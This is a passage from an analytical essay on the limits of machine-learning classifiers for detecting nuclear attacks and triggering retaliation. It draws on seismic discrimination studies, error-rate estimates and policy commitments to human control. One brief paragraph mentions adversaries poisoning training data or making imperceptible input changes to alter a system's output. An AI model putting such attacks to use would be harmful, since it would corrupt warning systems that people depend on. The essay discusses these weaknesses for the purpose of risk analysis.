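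Performance often drops when the data change. The clearest example comes from the Ostrava coal-mining region of the Czech Republic. In *Machine learning approaches to seismic event classification in the Ostrava region*, Skotnica, Pecha and colleagues (2025) trained networks to separate mining tremors, natural earthquakes and quarry blasts. They used about 40,000 recordings from 1992 to 2002. Their best network scored 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common classes equal weight.

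When the researchers applied a network trained on this archive to a newer station in the same region, with different instruments, the score fell to 0.39. The network labeled 3,568 of 5,379 mining tremors as natural earthquakes. Training on both sets of recordings raised the score on the newer station to 0.92, but this was possible only because the researchers had thousands of labeled events from the new instruments.

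Moving to another region can have a similar effect. In tests by Kong and colleagues, performance fell significantly in a region left out of training, though adding the P and S comparison as an input helped. Rathnayaka, Maguire and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Versus P/S Amplitude Ratios in Low-Yield Seismic Event Discrimination*, reached at least 90% accuracy with local data from the Kiruna mine in northern Sweden, but a network trained in the United States scored below 90% there. Differences in geology or blasting may explain the lower accuracy. The American explosions were single charges near the surface, while the Swedish miners fired series of charges 800 to 900 meters down.

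More training data does not always solve the problem. One of the networks that Kharita and colleagues built often classified landslides and similar surface events from around the world as explosions, and explosions close to the station as surface events. When they added examples of both to the training set, the network got better at classifying the surface events but still had trouble with the nearby explosions, which the original version had handled better.

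### Why an attack is harder to learn than an earthquake

The usual remedy for unfamiliar data is to retrain the model on examples from the new setting. *Effective u.s. Event Classification Through Model Ensembling*, a conference abstract, notes that this works when a catalog of events from the new region exists. No such catalog exists for decapitating nuclear attacks.

High accuracy means little with so few positive examples, because a warning system that always reported no attack would also be highly accurate. Even in the Ostrava archive, a program that labeled every event a mining tremor would be right 91.6% of the time.

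Engineers can make a network more sensitive to a rare class, but this produces more false alarms. When Skotnica and colleagues did so with one of their networks, the share of quarry blasts it recognized rose from 71% to 83%. The number of mining tremors it wrongly assigned to the two rare classes rose from about 30 to about 330, out of 5,107. Half of the events it then labeled as quarry blasts were something else.

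Designers can also make more training examples from the ones they have. Kong and colleagues had data from only 90 explosions, but many stations recorded each one, and the researchers cut every recording at 21 slightly different starting points, which gave them about 178,000 records. Varying the starting point teaches a network to ignore the exact starting time, but the network still has only 90 explosions to learn from. Similarly, a million simulated attacks based on a dozen scenarios would contain only a dozen ideas about how a war might begin.

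In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Hruby and Miller (2021) expect nuclear applications to need simulated data for this reason. Whoever designs a simulation has to decide how many warheads explode, which communication lines fail and in what order, and how long the lines stay silent. A classifier trained on the result learns to recognize the pattern the designers chose. It could miss an attacker who disabled communications a day before the first explosion, and mistake an accident that happened to fit the pattern for an attack.

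Simulated data can also differ from real recordings, for example by having less background noise. A network might then separate attacks from harmless events partly by whether the data look simulated. It could miss a real attack, and it would be especially likely to mistake an exercise tape, like the one that reached NORAD's live displays in 1979, for an attack, because the tape would look more like the simulated attacks in its training data than any real event could.

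Context can mislead a network in a similar way. Among the hand-picked features that Kharita and colleagues tested, the hour of the day was one of the most useful because quarries blast during working hours, but it carries no information about what an explosion looks like. If every simulated attack followed a crisis, a retaliation classifier could learn to treat the crisis itself as evidence, and lean toward reporting an attack whenever someone had armed it.

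The system's inputs would also be least familiar during a war, when it would matter most. The Ostrava network failed after a routine change of instruments. A war would destroy some sensors and leave others running on failing batteries, jamming would distort the signals, and technicians would replace equipment in a hurry. Hruby and Miller use the term "brittle failure" for a system that works well until a situation falls outside its training and then fails badly.

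A system that became less certain in unfamiliar conditions would be safer. The networks that Kharita and colleagues tested did lose confidence when signals were weak or came from far away. But a high score doesn't require a familiar input. Take a very simple classifier with one input $x$, the strength of a signal, and the score

$$p(\text{attack}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x-5)}}$$

The score is 73% at $x = 6$ and 99.3% at $x = 10$. If no training example was stronger than 10 and a volcanic eruption then produces a signal of 15, the score is 99.995%. The eruption gets a higher score than any training example, even though it lies outside the range of the training data, because the score measures distance from the boundary between the classes and not resemblance to past examples. Larger, more complicated networks can make the same kind of error.

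An enemy or a third party could also cause errors on purpose. Hruby and Miller describe attacks that corrupt the training data, and others that change the system's answer by altering an input too slightly for a person to notice.

### How far the accuracies are from the required rate

A rough calculation shows the size of the gap. The example country with 2% of the world's earthquakes would record about 300 a year of magnitude 4 or above. Suppose a classifier has to reject each one. The first two rows of the table use published error rates, and the last two show what the classifier would need to meet two of the earlier targets by itself.

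| Error rate per event | Basis | False readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40 | Srivastava and colleagues, all errors | 7 a year |
| 1 in 270 | Skotnica and colleagues, mining tremors wrongly labeled | 1 a year |
| 1 in 3.3 million | Needed if a false activation is as bad as a missed attack | 1 in 11,000 years |
| 1 in 300 million | Needed for the asteroid standard | 1 in a million years |

The published rates fall short by a factor of between 10,000 and 10 million, or four to seven orders of magnitude.

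This comparison is somewhat unfair to machine learning. Most of the earthquakes in the Pacific Northwest test had magnitudes of 1 to 2, and a nuclear attack should stand out far more clearly. A trigger could also average the results from many stations and add light sensors.

A false reading from the classifier would matter only if the silence condition also held. In the earlier example with serious damage and a one-hour limit, that condition held for about 79 minutes a year. If false readings were brief, came once a year and had nothing to do with the silence, the two would coincide about once in 6,000 years, which is not far from the less demanding target.

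But the estimate assumes the classifier performs as well as it did in testing. On the newer station, the Ostrava network mislabeled 70% of the mining tremors. At that error rate, the same calculation gives one coincidence about every 32 years. The result therefore depends far more on whether conditions resemble the training data than on whether accuracy is 94% or 98%.

By the rule of three, testers would need to run a classifier on about 900 million events without a mistake to show that it met the asteroid standard. The Pacific Northwest collection, one of the larger collections, covers about 70,000 events.

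### Whether general-purpose models change this

A general-purpose language model might do better with accidents that nobody listed in advance, because it is trained on a great deal of writing about the world. It could connect a flash near a radar base with a report of a bomber in trouble, even if no designer had thought of that combination. Petrov used context in a similar way. This is the best reason to think the newest models could improve on a sensor classifier.

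Lieutenant General John Shanahan, writing for the Arms Control Association in September 2025, judged that language models remained "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis behind nuclear decisions. This is an expert's opinion about the models of 2025, not a measurement. The models of 2026 are more capable, so they need a new test.

A good test would use new scenarios instead of the famous false alarms, which are described in the models' training data. A model that dismisses the 1983 alarm may only be reproducing the known outcome. People with no connection to the developer would write the scenarios and include raw sensor records as well as prose. The scenarios could come in pairs with nearly identical readings, where one is a real attack and the other is an accident that can be identified by a single clue. Testers would count missed attacks and false alarms, check whether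 the model's stated confidence matched how often it was right, and see whether its answer changed when they reworded a report or removed a sensor. Military crews could work through the same cases for comparison.

If a model handled 3,000 independent accident scenarios in such a test without once calling for a launch, the rule of three would put its error rate below 1 in 1,000 per scenario. If an armed system met one such situation every ten years, that would mean less than one false activation in 10,000 years. Meeting the asteroid standard would take 300,000 scenarios. A large team might write that many, but the figures would still apply only to the kinds of accident the team had imagined.

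The model, like a crew, could add to the sensor readings only by using outside information, which could be forged. Shanahan warns that adversaries could fabricate audio or video of political and military leaders during a crisis. A system that relied on radio broadcasts to learn whether the capital still existed would have to allow for fake broadcasts.

A model that could block a launch but not start one would be much safer. Its mistakes could cause the system to miss an attack, but could not directly cause a false activation. However, designers who trusted the model might lower the number of explosions required or shorten the wait, which could make a false activation more likely.

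### Disagreements over AI in nuclear command

The argument for full automation is mostly about time. Lowther and McGiffin, two American military educators who proposed an AI-based system in 2019, argued that faster weapons could leave a president too little time to decide. Hruby and Miller reply that it is hard to see why a nuclear war would be better fought at machine speed. The time argument supports a machine that launches on warning, but it fits a retaliation trigger poorly because such a trigger acts only after impact.

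Deterrence is a better argument for a retaliation trigger. Hruby and Miller accept that this argument has some force, and they think states with small or vulnerable arsenals could find automation attractive. But they rate automated retaliation as the riskiest use of AI in nuclear command and say states should avoid it. They are more favorable to AI that makes communications more reliable or helps leaders understand a situation, but more cautious about its use in early warning, where training data are sparse and a person may not notice an error in time.

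James Winnefeld, a retired American admiral, has proposed a way to deal with the loss of the leadership without machine learning. While missiles seemed to be in flight, the president would decide what should happen if he or she were killed. The forces would carry out that decision only after confirming several nuclear explosions and waiting a number of hours. The president would therefore be deciding about a particular attack, using whatever was known about the attacker, rather than setting a general rule in advance. But a person or a machine would still have to confirm the explosions.

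States may never let a machine decide whether to retaliate. Shanahan wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. Hruby and Miller are less sure that states will rule out automated retaliation completely. They cite Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, who expect any AI in nuclear systems to follow hand-written rules because the consequences of failure are so severe.

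Even then, learned software could influence the decision. A simple rule that requires four nuclear explosions needs a count of explosions, and a classifier could supply it. The rule would look transparent, but its most important input would come from a network that nobody could fully inspect. Similarly, Shanahan worries most that AI in sensors, intelligence systems and conventional forces will give leaders false confidence in what they are told. He notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems, and that many others feed into them. Leaders might not know that AI had shaped a report, so he wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

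AI may also increase the demand for automated retaliation. Shanahan warns that if AI made submarines and mobile missiles easier to find, states would lose confidence that their forces could survive a first strike. Such a government would have more reason to want a trigger that fires quickly, and less time to let the trigger wait for communication lines to be restored.

Hays takes a middle position, arguing that the United States should use AI as it modernizes nuclear command, provided it preserves meaningful human control.

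### Official commitments to human control

France, the United Kingdom and the United States said in a 2022 working paper for the United Nations that they would maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. According to Shanahan, the paper does not mention AI, which makes it broader than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi.

An early draft of an American political declaration on military AI contained similar language about nuclear weapons, but the final version does not mention them.

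American law and military policy also call for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Hays quotes Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, a policy statement that AI should not compromise "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions. He added that the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

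These statements seem to exclude an automated retaliation system, but a government that wanted one could argue that the leader exercised human control by arming it, or that a crew performing mechanical steps was in the loop. To close this gap, a commitment would have to require a human decision after the sensors had reported explosions, made by someone with the authority and information to refuse.
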